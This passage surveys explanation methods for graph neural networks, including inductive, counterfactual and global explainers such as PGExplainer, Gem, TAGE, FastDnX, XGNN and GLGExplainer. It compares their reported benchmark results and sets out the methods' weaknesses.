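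Many explainers scored exactly zero on the synthetic graphs with triangles, which Zhang, Betala and Agarwal attribute mostly to their own procedure. The most frequent pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. The procedure then marked every node, so the penalty had nothing to act on and the new GNN trained like the ordinary one. PGExplainer was one of two explainers with some non-zero gains, but the many zeros make the ranking of explainers on that dataset unreliable.

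The score also assumes that each graph has a causal part whose relation to the label stays the same in every population. That assumption is about the data, but an explainer is supposed to describe the GNN. If a GNN relies on a misleading background pattern, an explainer that faithfully highlights the pattern will get a low EGS, while one that ignores the GNN and finds the true cause will get a high one. Using one pattern per explainer also removes the differences between individual explanations, including which of two motifs each one highlights.

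EGS doesn't measure how well a trained PGExplainer handles shifted graphs, because the explainers run on the ordinary GNN under its training conditions and only the new GNN is tested on shifted graphs. Its data include the correct groups for molecules of every weight, so a researcher could train PGExplainer on the lightest quarter and check how well it finds those groups in the heaviest quarter.

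## What other explainers can be applied to new instances?

PGExplainer learns one function in advance, then explains each new instance in a single pass. Some other explainers instead learn a generator or a simpler copy of the GNN, while others must still run part of an optimisation for every prediction.

### Growing a connected subgraph

PGExplainer scores each edge independently of which others it keeps, so the edges in its explanation may not be connected. RG-Explainer, which Shan, Shen and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2021), builds the explanation one node at a time.

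To explain a node's prediction, RG-Explainer starts from that node. At each step, a small network scores the neighbours of the current subgraph and a "stop" option, and RG-Explainer picks one. For account B in the payment network, it could add C, then D, and then stop. The network's inputs mark the nodes already chosen, so if either of two edges is enough to preserve a prediction, RG-Explainer can add one and stop. PGExplainer's fixed scores can't express that choice. For a prediction about a whole graph, there is no obvious starting node, so a second network, the *seed locator*, chooses one using the GNN's embeddings.

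RG-Explainer trains by reinforcement learning. It tries out subgraphs and learns from a reward, which is high if the subgraph is small and the GNN still makes the same prediction on it. Since the reward comes only once the subgraph is complete, RG-Explainer scores each earlier step by completing the subgraph M times from that point and averaging the rewards. A ten-step explanation therefore takes 9M + 1 runs of the GNN during training. Once trained, RG-Explainer needs only one pass of its own network per step.

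On Tree-Grid, RG-Explainer had an explanation AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.714 for GNNExplainer and 0.679 for PGExplainer. It had the highest score on five of the six standard datasets. When Shan and colleagues trained the two learned explainers, RG-Explainer and PGExplainer, on only 10% of the Tree-Grid instances and tested them on the rest, RG-Explainer still scored much higher.

On BA-2motifs, RG-Explainer scored 0.657 and PGExplainer only 0.133. A score that far below 0.5 means that PGExplainer separated the motif from the background but ranked the background higher. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.867. Bad starting nodes lowered RG-Explainer's score. Its seed locator chose a node in the motif in about 66% of these graphs, much better than the 20% expected by chance, but the other third of the explanations started in the wrong place.

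RG-Explainer also cannot produce disconnected explanations, because it grows each one from a single seed. If a molecule has two NO<sub>2</sub> groups far apart, it can include both only by also including a path of irrelevant atoms between them.

### Learning from explanations computed beforehand

*Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Lan and Li, 2021) treats explanation as a supervised learning problem. Its explainer, Gem, first computes an explanation for every training instance by deleting edges, then trains a network to predict those explanations from the graph.

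Gem measures an edge's importance by how much the GNN's loss rises when that edge is deleted. For account B, assuming "fraud" is the correct label, the loss rises by 1.71 without B–C, 0.27 without C–D and 0.05 without A–B. Gem goes through the edges from least to most important, permanently deletes each one whose removal does no harm, and then keeps up to K of the most important edges that remain.

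A graph autoencoder learns from these stored explanations. Its GCN computes a vector $z_i$ for every node, and the weight of the edge between i and j is $\sigma(z_i \cdot z_j)$. For node classification, the GCN takes each node's distance from the target as input. Gem doesn't use the embeddings of the GNN being explained.

Gem's six-edge explanations preserved 97.1% of predictions on BA-Shapes, compared with 90.7% for PGExplainer and 88.2% for GNNExplainer. On Tree-Cycles, six-edge explanations from PGExplainer preserved 94.4%, compared with 86.1% for Gem. Gem took 0.5 milliseconds per explanation on both datasets, while PGExplainer took about 6.6 milliseconds and GNNExplainer took more than 200.

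The price of that speed shows up on real molecules. Lin and colleagues report accuracy for the stored explanations as well as for the generator's. The two figures may cover different molecules, but the gap is large:

| MUTAG, edges kept | Stored explanations | Gem's generator | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90.7% | 66.3% | 67.1% |
| 20 | 94.2% | 78.0% | 74.9% |
| 25 | 95.2% | 82.1% | 75.8% |
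| 30 | 95.8% | 83.4% | 80.9% |

Most of Gem's errors at 15 edges therefore seem to come from the generator, not the edge deletions. Computing the stored explanations took an average of about 0.09 seconds per molecule. A user who can wait that long might get better explanations by running the deletions directly on the new molecule, using the GNN's predicted label in place of the correct one.

Gem measures the loss against the correct label. If the GNN misclassifies a training instance, the edges that pushed it towards the wrong label count as harmful, and Gem deletes them. The stored explanation then shows the evidence for the correct label and leaves out the reason for the mistake.

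The stored explanations can also have hindsight bias. In the star with three x edges and two y edges, the GNN correctly answers that there are more x edges. Deleting the y edges doesn't hurt this prediction, so Gem removes both. Once they are gone, Gem can also remove two of the x edges without hurting the prediction, leaving a single x edge, as erasure search does. This follows from the published algorithm if the GNN gives its answers a probability of almost 1, though Lin and colleagues didn't test such a task. Training one generator on many such explanations wouldn't correct the bias.

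### A generator without stored explanations

*PAGE* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses a graph autoencoder but skips the edge deletions. It splits each node's vector into two parts and builds the edge weights from the first part alone. A small extra network, the *discriminator*, learns to predict the GNN's output from that same part. In a second training stage, the discriminator stays fixed while the encoder learns to produce explanations on which the GNN's prediction matches the discriminator's. Training only makes the first part predictive of the GNN's output, although Qiu and colleagues call it "causal".

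With five edges on BA-Shapes, PAGE preserved 91.1% of predictions, GNNExplainer 67.6%, Gem 64.7% and PGExplainer 53.4%. But in Lin and colleagues' own experiments, Gem scored 93.4% with five edges on the same dataset. The two results for Gem differ by 28.7 percentage points, which is more than the gap between most pairs of these explainers, so the ranking isn't reliable.

On molecules, whether PAGE does better than GNNExplainer depends on how much of the graph the explanation keeps. With 90% of the edges, PAGE preserved 83.4% of predictions on MUTAG and GNNExplainer 78.3%. With half the edges, GNNExplainer preserved slightly more, 65.0% against 63.5%. It also preserved more on NCI1, a set of compounds screened against cancer cells, with 64.2% against 58.1%.

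PAGE trained on MUTAG in 78 seconds and then produced all its explanations in 0.09 seconds. GNNExplainer took 534 seconds to produce its explanations, so PAGE would have been faster overall after about 15% of them. PGExplainer needed 340 seconds of training, while Gem needed 24 seconds, plus more than 150 seconds for the edge deletions.

### One explainer for many tasks

A GNN often handles more than one prediction task. In PPI, a dataset of interacting proteins, every protein has 121 yes-or-no labels for different functions. PGExplainer learns to explain one task at a time, so it needs 121 training runs, one for each label. *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a single explainer, TAGE, for all the tasks.

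TAGE treats the model as a GNN that computes embeddings, followed by a small classifier for each task. To explain a prediction, it first uses gradients to measure how strongly each number in the embedding supports the classifier's answer. These measurements form a *condition vector* p. A network like PGExplainer's then scores the edges, with p controlling which parts of the embeddings it uses:

$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i;\, z_j] \otimes \sigma(f(p))\big)$$

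Here f is a learned linear function and ⊗ multiplies entry by entry. For node classification, the target node's embedding is a third input, as in PGExplainer.

TAGE trains without tasks or labels. It draws random condition vectors in which only a few numbers are large, and learns to pick subgraphs whose embeddings match the full graph's in the corresponding dimensions and differ from the embeddings of other graphs.

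Xie and colleagues also tested whether a PGExplainer trained on one task could explain another. The table gives the range of fidelity+ scores, where higher is better.

| Tasks | PGExplainer, trained on the same task | PGExplainer, trained on another task | TAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| four molecular properties | 0.18 to 0.47 | −0.25 to 0.03 | 0.19 to 0.60 |
| five protein functions | 0.18 to 0.35 | −0.02 to 0.22 | 0.27 to 0.50 |
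| fraud by buyers, sellers and reviews | 0.20 to 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0.27 to 0.65 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that explainers trained on one task fail on others. Their results on molecules support this, as do those on proteins, with one exception. But in the fraud data from an online shop, the explainer trained on buyers scored 0.55 on sellers, while the one trained on sellers scored only 0.32. Some tasks evidently depend on similar edges, and a PGExplainer can perform poorly even on the task it was trained on.

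TAGE had the highest score on every task without training on any of them. Xie and colleagues suggest that matching embeddings is a stricter test than matching predictions, because quite different embeddings can lead to the same prediction. If they are right, TAGE may also be less prone to hindsight bias, though they didn't test this. A single x edge reproduces the answer "more x than y", but it wouldn't reproduce an embedding that records both counts.

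Xie and colleagues estimate that explaining predictions for all 121 protein functions would take 0.83 days of computing with TAGE, 10.7 with PGExplainer and 28 with GNNExplainer. TAGE saves time because it is trained only once for all the tasks. After training, it is somewhat slower than PGExplainer at explaining each task. The tasks must also share one embedding model, so TAGE would need retraining for a GNN with different embeddings.

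### A linear copy of the GNN

Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023), in *Distill n' Explain*, replace the GNN with a surrogate so simple that its predictions are easy to take apart. The surrogate is a linear GNN:

$$\hat{Y} = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{A}^{L} X \Theta)$$

The matrix $\tilde{A}$ holds the graph's edges, including one from each node to itself, scaled by the number of neighbours. X holds the node features, and Θ is the only learned parameter. This surrogate is trained to match the GNN's predictions, whereas STORE's is trained on the dataset's labels. It needs only the GNN's outputs, and training took between 3 and 32 seconds on eight datasets.

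The work left for each node depends on which of two versions the user chooses. One version, DnX, runs a new optimisation for every node to find node weights that add up to 1 and keep the surrogate's output as close as possible to the original. This is still per-instance fitting, but the problem is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local solution as GNNExplainer can. Over ten runs on a GCN, the standard deviation of DnX's accuracy was at most 0.4 percentage points on each synthetic dataset, compared with 1 to 9 points for GNNExplainer.

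FastDnX needs no optimisation. In a linear model, the output for a node is a sum of one term per nearby node, so FastDnX only has to compute those terms and compare them with the total. The toy payment network happens to be linear already, and B's final number breaks down like this:

| Account | Disputed payments | Multiplier | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
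| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The contributions add up to 4.5. This explanation ranks accounts but not the links between them. A contributes nothing because it has no disputes, even though deleting the edge A–B would lower B's number by 0.25.

FastDnX was up to 65,000 times faster than GNNExplainer and found more of the planted motif nodes on most of the synthetic datasets. But Pereira and colleagues also tested a baseline that uses only the graph's structure, not the GNN or the node features. It ranks nodes by their entries in $\tilde{A}^3$. When the model was a GCN, this baseline beat every explainer on all six synthetic datasets, with accuracies from 90.4% to 99.9%. A high score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that an explainer describes the model.

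The results on Bitcoin-Alpha, a network of traders who rate one another, are better evidence because they come from running the GNN. When Pereira and colleagues used explanations at 50% sparsity, the GNN's accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points with FastDnX, 10.2 with PGExplainer and 14.8 with GNNExplainer. On three citation networks, the differences between explainers were small.

Explaining a surrogate is useful only if it behaves like the GNN, and the two agreed on 86.6% to 99.9% of nodes. Pereira and colleagues prove that if the two models' outputs differ by at most α, an explanation's error on the GNN is at most 2α above a bound on its error for the surrogate. That limit must also hold for graphs to which the user has applied the explanation, but the surrogate trains only on the original graph. The surrogate also trains on the predictions for all nodes, so these experiments don't show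 how well it explains nodes that join later. Pereira and colleagues don't expect either version to work well on whole graphs without a stronger linear model.

### Pre-training, then fitting again

ReFine, from *Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021), combines a learned explainer with a separate fit to each new graph. It first trains one explainer for each class, with an additional loss term that makes explanations similar within a class and different between classes. To explain a new graph, ReFine fine-tunes the explainer for the predicted class. It samples a fixed number of edges, runs the GNN on them, and adjusts the explainer so that the sampled edges reproduce the original prediction. The printed loss for this step averages over many graphs, but the text describes fine-tuning on a specific instance, as do Chen and colleagues.

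This fine-tuning again requires repeated GNN runs for each explanation, and it can in principle bring back hindsight bias. As with closing the amortisation gap, further fitting could improve the explanation for account B but spoil the one for the star. Wang and colleagues argue that sampling edges at random limits overfitting to the instance. But random sampling doesn't change what the loss rewards, so it seems unlikely to prevent hindsight bias.

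Part of the problem arises before fine-tuning, because choosing an explainer by the predicted class gives it the prediction it has to explain. GraphMask avoids this look-ahead.

The table shows how often the explanation alone reproduced the prediction, averaged over different explanation sizes.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | ReFine before fine-tuning | ReFine after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
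| MUTAG | 0.895 | 0.631 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| VG-5 (objects in photographs) | 0.895 | 0.790 | 0.906 | 0.914 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.535 | 0.504 | 0.587 | 0.636 |
| BA-3motif | 0.528 | 0.586 | 0.616 | 0.630 |

Fine-tuning improved ReFine's results on every dataset, but ReFine had most of its lead over PGExplainer before fine-tuning. The measure can't be used to detect hindsight bias, because fine-tuning optimises exactly what is being measured. On BA-3motif, where the motif is known, fine-tuning raised the share of motif edges among the top five picks only from 0.299 to 0.304. A user who cares about speed could therefore skip fine-tuning with little loss.

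### What the explainers take from the GNN

These designs also differ in whether they consult the GNN about the new instance.

| Explainer | Learned once | Computed for each new instance | Input from the GNN for that instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | edge scorer | one pass | embeddings |
| RG-Explainer | rule for adding nodes and stopping | one pass per step | none for nodes, embeddings for graphs |
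| Gem and PAGE | graph autoencoder | one pass | none |
| TAGE | edge scorer for all tasks | one gradient and one pass | embeddings and the classifier's gradient |
| FastDnX | linear surrogate | a sum over nearby nodes | none |
| DnX | linear surrogate | a convex optimisation | none |
| ReFine | one explainer per class | repeated GNN runs and updates | predicted class, outputs and gradients |

An explainer that takes no input from the GNN returns the same explanation whatever the GNN predicts. If a bank retrains its GNN and account B is no longer flagged, an old Gem generator would still highlight the same edges. It would also give the same explanation for two GNNs that reached their predictions in different ways. With DnX and FastDnX, the user can compare the surrogate's prediction with the GNN's and knows not to trust the explanation if they differ.

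### Training the explainer with the GNN

Self-explaining models train the edge selector and the GNN together. In the 2024 journal version of the PGExplainer paper, Luo and colleagues first train a GNN as usual and then continue training it jointly with PGExplainer's network, using the loss

$$\sum_i \Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(y_i, f(G_i)\big) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{CE}\big(y_i, f(\hat{G}_{i,k})\big)\Big]$$

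where $y_i$ is the correct label, $G_i$ the full graph and $\hat{G}_{i,k}$ a sampled explanation. The GNN learns to classify both.

| Dataset | AUC, PGExplainer | AUC, joint training | Accuracy, original GNN | Accuracy, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Joint training improved the explanations most on Tree-Grid, where accuracy fell by one point. Luo and colleagues also tried it on five graph-classification datasets, and accuracy rose on all five, by up to 17.8%. One likely reason the explanations improved is that the GNN trains on weighted graphs, which makes its feedback to the explainer more reliable.

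However, the method no longer explains an existing model. The AUCs of 0.68 and 0.82 on Tree-Grid come from two different GNNs, and the second may simply rely more on the motif. Joint training is therefore an option only for someone who is free to replace the model. A bank that must justify a decision its current GNN made last month can't use a new GNN's explanation.

It also does not guarantee that the explanation is the reason for the prediction. Luo and colleagues' GNN also learns to classify the full graph, so its predictions from the full graph can depend on edges outside the explanation. If the GNN receives only the explanation, the selector can encode the answer in its choice of edges, as with the green and violet nodes described earlier. In *From GNNs to Trees* (2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues argue that models which attribute their decisions to subgraphs overemphasize local structure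 and may overlook dependencies between distant parts of a graph.

### Learning which edits change a prediction

A *counterfactual* explanation is a small change to the graph that would alter the prediction. For account B, deleting B–C is enough to remove the fraud flag, so the usual explanation, B–C and C–D, includes an unnecessary edge. Deleting the usual explanation can also fail to alter the prediction. If either of two edges is enough to preserve a prediction, an explainer may keep only one of them, and deleting that one leaves the prediction unchanged. *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* therefore includes PGExplainer in its tests to show that deleting PGExplainer's explanations is a poor way to find counterfactuals.

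CF-GNNExplainer, an early method, searches for deletions separately for each prediction. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) identifies the restriction to deletions as the method's main limitation, because some predictions can't be changed that way. For example, if a star has no x edges, the GNN predicts that x edges are not in the majority, and no deletion can put them in the majority without an x edge being added.

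Learned counterfactual explainers, such as INDUCE and RCExplainer, avoid a new search for each instance. RCExplainer, which did well in *GNNX-BENCH*, has a network that takes the embeddings of two nodes and predicts whether the edge between them belongs in the counterfactual. RCExplainer's main aim is to make counterfactuals robust, according to *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023).

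*CLEAR* (2022) generates an entire new graph. Its encoder compresses the input graph into a random vector, and its decoder turns the vector into a similar graph with a weight for every possible edge. CLEAR can therefore add edges as well as remove them, and once trained it can generate counterfactuals for unseen graphs. It needs access to training data and is designed only for graph classification.

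## Is a learned explainer a global explanation of the model?

PGExplainer learns from many predictions, but it explains them one at a time. Luo and colleagues nevertheless say it provides a "global understanding" of the GNN. Their reviewers disagreed, partly because "global" can mean several things.

### The dispute over the word "global"

Luo and colleagues say that the shared parameters let PGExplainer offer "model-level explanations for each instance". A reviewer of their paper called these explanations "still fundamentally local", since each applies to a single node or graph. From several molecules in the paper's first figure, Luo and colleagues conclude that mutagens contain an NO<sub>2</sub> group. The reviewer pointed out that someone has to compare the separate explanations to reach that conclusion, which is the kind of extra analysis that Luo and colleagues criticise GNNExplainer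 for needing. The reviewer quoted their reply, "We provide an explanation for each instance", as confirmation that PGExplainer is a local explainer, but allowed an exception if the shared network is simple enough for a person to interpret.

Another reviewer disagreed that explaining many predictions together is the only worthwhile aim. The reviewer argued that data protection law requires an explanation of the single decision that affects a person. A customer whose account a bank has flagged wants to know why the bank flagged it, and a summary of how the GNN treats accounts in general wouldn't help much. The reviewer also noted that GNNExplainer can explain groups through its prototypes.

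The meta-reviewer of Luo and colleagues' paper asked them to avoid the label "global explanations". They still promise a "global understanding" in the published conclusion, but later researchers have mostly agreed with the reviewers that the method is not global. The survey by Yuan, Yu and colleagues lists both PGExplainer and GraphMask as instance-level methods, and *GNNX-BENCH* describes PGExplainer as instance-level but inductive.

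### An explanation, a rule and a statement

Suppose a GNN classifies a molecule with one NO<sub>2</sub> group as mutagenic. Three different things could count as explaining the GNN:

| | In this example | Use on a new molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one prediction | the bonds in this molecule's NO<sub>2</sub> group | none |
| Rule that produces explanations | PGExplainer's 2,689 trained parameters | finds the important bonds |
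| Readable statement about the GNN | "It predicts 'mutagenic' if the molecule contains NO<sub>2</sub>" | predicts the GNN's answer |

A learned explainer is a rule that produces explanations. It scores the bonds of every molecule, mutagenic or not, so a user can't work out from the scores what the GNN will predict. The readable statement does allow this, and anyone can test it on new molecules and find that it is false.

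The reviewer's exception for simple networks is hard to satisfy. Even the linear explainer that Luo and colleagues tested would have 41 parameters for graph classification, and 40 of them multiply numbers in the GNN's embeddings. Those numbers have no names or obvious meanings, so a person still couldn't understand the explainer's rule by reading it.

*Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) makes a similar distinction for counterfactuals. A local explainer gives a rule for finding a counterfactual for any input, but that rule can be as complicated as an optimisation algorithm. Huang, Kosan and colleagues want a global rule that experts in other fields can understand without knowing about deep learning. By the same reasoning, GNNExplainer also gives a general rule, which is to run its optimisation.

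### XGNN: generating a typical graph

*XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) searches for a graph that the GNN would assign to a given class with the highest probability. It uses reinforcement learning to train a generator that starts from a single node, such as a carbon atom, and adds one edge at a time, either between existing nodes or to a new one. The reward is higher if the GNN gives the class a high probability, both for the current graph and for ten completed versions of it, and lower if the graph breaks rules, such as by giving an atom too many bonds. If the total reward is negative, XGNN undoes the step.

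For a GNN that detects cycles, every graph XGNN generated for the "cyclic" class contained a cycle, and none of those for the "acyclic" class did. For a GNN trained on the smaller MUTAG dataset, the graphs XGNN generated for the "mutagenic" class often contained carbon rings and NO<sub>2</sub>.

Many of the non-mutagenic graphs contained chlorine, but XGNN also generated graphs with chlorine that the GNN classified as mutagenic. A reader therefore can't conclude from the non-mutagenic graphs that the GNN treats chlorine as a sign of safety. A high-scoring graph shows one way to get a prediction, but not which other graphs get the same one.

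The main weakness is that the generated graphs may not exist in reality. Yuan, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs may not be real compounds, because the only chemical rule they enforce is the limit on how many bonds each atom can form. The GNN's predictions for such graphs may also be a poor guide to how it treats real molecules.

Two later methods try to make the graphs more realistic. *GIN-Graph* (2025) trains its generator against a discriminator network and filters the results with a validity score. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) samples graphs that resemble the training data and keeps the one with the highest probability for the class. Both still return examples, so the reader has to work out the general pattern.

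### GLGExplainer: a formula built from local explanations

GLGExplainer, from *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022), turns PGExplainer's outputs into a logical formula:

1. Run PGExplainer on every graph and keep only the edges above a threshold, which leaves one or more connected pieces per graph.
2. Use a small GNN to compute a vector for each piece, and assign the piece to the nearest of a few learned *concepts*.
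3. Record which concepts occur in each graph.
4. Train another small network to predict the original GNN's output from this record, and extract a formula from it.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues tested this on BAMultiShapes, a set of random graphs with up to three motifs (a house, a grid and a wheel). A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of them. GLGExplainer's formula matched this rule except that it also put graphs with all three motifs in class 1. The GNN had misclassified every such training graph, so the formula correctly captured the model's error.

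On test graphs, the network behind the formula reproduced 96% of the GNN's predictions on BAMultiShapes, 85% on a hospital contact network and 81% on the 4,337 mutagenicity molecules. The mutagenicity formula is "mutagenic if NO<sub>2</sub>", which doesn't fit about one prediction in five. Deriving it also required prior knowledge, because Azzolin, Longa and colleagues chose the PGExplainer threshold that best recovered the known chemical groups. For the other two datasets, they cut each ranking at the first large drop in edge weight, which doesn't require knowing the motif.

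GLGExplainer's main weakness is that it depends on the local explanations. If the pieces PGExplainer extracts don't differ between classes, GLGExplainer can't find a formula. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues suggest using this to test local explanations, taking a poor formula as a sign that they are poor.

### GCFExplainer: a few counterfactuals for many graphs

GCFExplainer (Huang, Kosan and colleagues) searches for a small set of graphs that the GNN assigns to the desired class. Each should be close to as many graphs in the undesired class as possible. For a mutagenic molecule, it gives a similar molecule that the GNN classifies as non-mutagenic.

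The search is a random walk in which each step adds, removes or relabels a node or edge. The walk favours graphs close to many inputs and tends to return to desired-class graphs it has already visited. It also occasionally jumps back to an input, usually one that lacks a close counterfactual. After 50,000 steps, GCFExplainer selects graphs one at a time, always choosing the one that covers the most additional inputs.

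With ten graphs, it covered 37% of the mutagenic molecules, 28% of the undesired class in NCI1, 15% in AIDS and 11% in a protein dataset. The standard for coverage is fairly loose, because the number of edits can be up to a tenth of the total number of nodes and edges in the two graphs. For two molecules of average size in the mutagenicity data, this allows 12 edits.

Some of the graphs do suggest a general rule. In the AIDS data, one counterfactual covered four inactive molecules and suggested changing ketones and ethers into aldehydes. The local explainers suggested deleting different bonds in each molecule.

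Low coverage is the main weakness, since the ten graphs leave 63% of the mutagenic molecules without a close counterfactual. The user must also work out what the inputs near each graph have in common. *COMRECGC* (2025) addresses this by looking for changes that many inputs share. *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) builds global counterfactuals into the GNN's training, so this method can't explain a model already in use.

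### Newer methods that return rules

*LogicXGNN* objects that earlier methods measure the fidelity of abstract concepts, while users see each concept as a drawing of a subgraph. It therefore tests whether rules based on the drawings reproduce the GNN's predictions. A prediction counts as wrong if no class's rule applies or if more than one does. The table shows the results in percent for GLGExplainer, the 2024 method GraphTrail and LogicXGNN itself.

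| Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 31.1 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP (molecules) | no rules | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 39.0 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 9.6 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB-B | 0.0 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

GLGExplainer's 39% on mutagenicity is less than half the 81% its developers reported under their own measure. One reason is that the subgraph for one class was part of the subgraph for the other, so both rules could apply to the same molecule. GraphTrail's 50% on BBBP is no better than always predicting the same class, because the measure weights both classes equally. None of its subgraphs for BBBP were chemically valid.

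LogicXGNN builds rules without using local explanations. It gives each node a code that combines the shape of its L-hop neighbourhood with whether a few numbers in the node's embedding exceed certain thresholds. A decision tree learns which codes lead to which class, and further trees translate the codes into input features such as atom types. The rules can become long. On BAMultiShapes, LogicXGNN needed a tree ten levels deep to recover the complete rule, although a person can state it in one sentence. LogicXGNN builds its rules only from training graphs that the GNN classified correctly, so the rules may miss mistakes like the one GLGExplainer exposed.

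For node classification, the strongest results come from *GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025). It picks a few typical nodes per class, called *exemplars*, whose embeddings are close to those of many other nodes in the class. A large language model then writes a short program to distinguish each exemplar's group from other nodes. It revises the program using the nodes that the program gets wrong, and translates the final version into a plain-language rule. A node belongs to a class if it satisfies the rule for any of that class's exemplars.

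These rules matched 78% to 93% of the GNN's predictions on eight datasets. None of the three older methods exceeded 56% on any dataset, and GLGExplainer ran out of memory or found no formula on six of the eight. The 60 people surveyed preferred the text to a drawing of the subgraph in 200 of 300 comparisons, though this doesn't show that they understood the GNN better.

On a dataset of active and inactive users of a question-answering site, the rule for inactive users revealed an error in the GNN. The rule described these users as connected to other inactive users because the GNN labelled their neighbours as inactive too, when in fact most of those neighbours are active. As here, the rules can refer to the GNN's predictions for neighbouring nodes, so they may explain one prediction by pointing to others that also need explaining.

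A rule can match most predictions and still fail on some. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) derives rules that provably always hold for a restricted type of GNN that averages messages and has no negative weights. On one dataset, it found an average of 29 rules with no conditions, which means that the GNN makes those predictions whatever the input. The paper calls these rules "clearly absurd", but they correctly describe what the GNN learned. Rules that always hold can also be hard to read. On another dataset, the rules that explained individual predictions had 25 conditions on average.

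### Pooling a learned explainer's outputs

A user can also pool a trained PGExplainer's outputs into statements about a class. The user runs it on many instances, keeps the top-scoring edges, groups similar subgraphs and counts how often each group occurs for each predicted class. GraphMask's counts of edge types by layer are a simple example of pooling.

Pooling explanations is easiest when all instances have the same parts. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a survey on dementia research, describes averaging each brain region's importance over all patients. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) pools the importance of node features, which every node shares. Molecules have no fixed parts, so GLGExplainer has to learn which pieces belong together.

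The counts must include the other classes. Suppose PGExplainer explains 100 molecules that the GNN calls mutagenic and 100 that it calls non-mutagenic:

| Piece kept by PGExplainer | Predicted mutagenic | Predicted non-mutagenic |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon ring | 80 | 75 |
| NO<sub>2</sub> | 70 | 5 |

The ring is the most common piece in the mutagenic class, but NO<sub>2</sub> distinguishes the classes much better. The rule "mutagenic if the explanation contains NO<sub>2</sub>" agrees with the GNN on 70 + 95 = 165 of the 200 molecules, or 83%.

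A reader will probably take this to mean "mutagenic if the *molecule* contains NO<sub>2</sub>", which is a different claim. Suppose another 20 of the non-mutagenic molecules contain an NO<sub>2</sub> group that PGExplainer didn't keep. The second rule then agrees with the GNN on only 145 molecules, or 73%. Such a gap could arise because PGExplainer looks ahead to the GNN's final embeddings. The user should therefore test the statement on whole molecules, including some that were not used in the pooling.

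Pooling can average out random errors, but not errors that all the explanations share. When the task is to check whether a star has more x edges than y edges, erasure search keeps one x edge if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. The rule "yes if the explanation contains an x edge" therefore matches every prediction. The same rule fails when applied to the stars themselves, because it answers yes for any star with one x edge and two y edges.

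GraphMask avoids this bias. But GLGExplainer's formulas record only whether a concept occurs, not how often, so they couldn't express "more x than y" even with perfect explanations.

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, argue that explanatory subgraphs often contain irrelevant details specific to one node, which make the resulting rules less general. For linear GNNs like FastDnX's surrogate, they find a minimal set of features that is enough to preserve each node's predicted class, then train decision trees on these sets. Minimal sets can bring back hindsight bias if "enough" only means that the prediction stays the same when all other features are deleted. An abductive explanation, as logicians usually define it, meets a stricter test because it must guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features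 take.

A global explanation should also stay the same when the explainer is retrained. In *LogicXGNN*'s tests on mutagenicity, the subgraphs that GLGExplainer produced from PGExplainer's outputs were only 40% consistent across runs.

Explanations that work well individually may still work poorly as a set. Huang, Kosan and colleagues selected the ten counterfactuals from RCExplainer, a learned explainer, that together covered the most inputs. On NCI1, these covered 15% of the undesired class, slightly less than the 17% covered by ten real graphs chosen from the dataset without any explainer. GCFExplainer, which searched for counterfactuals shared across inputs, covered 28%.
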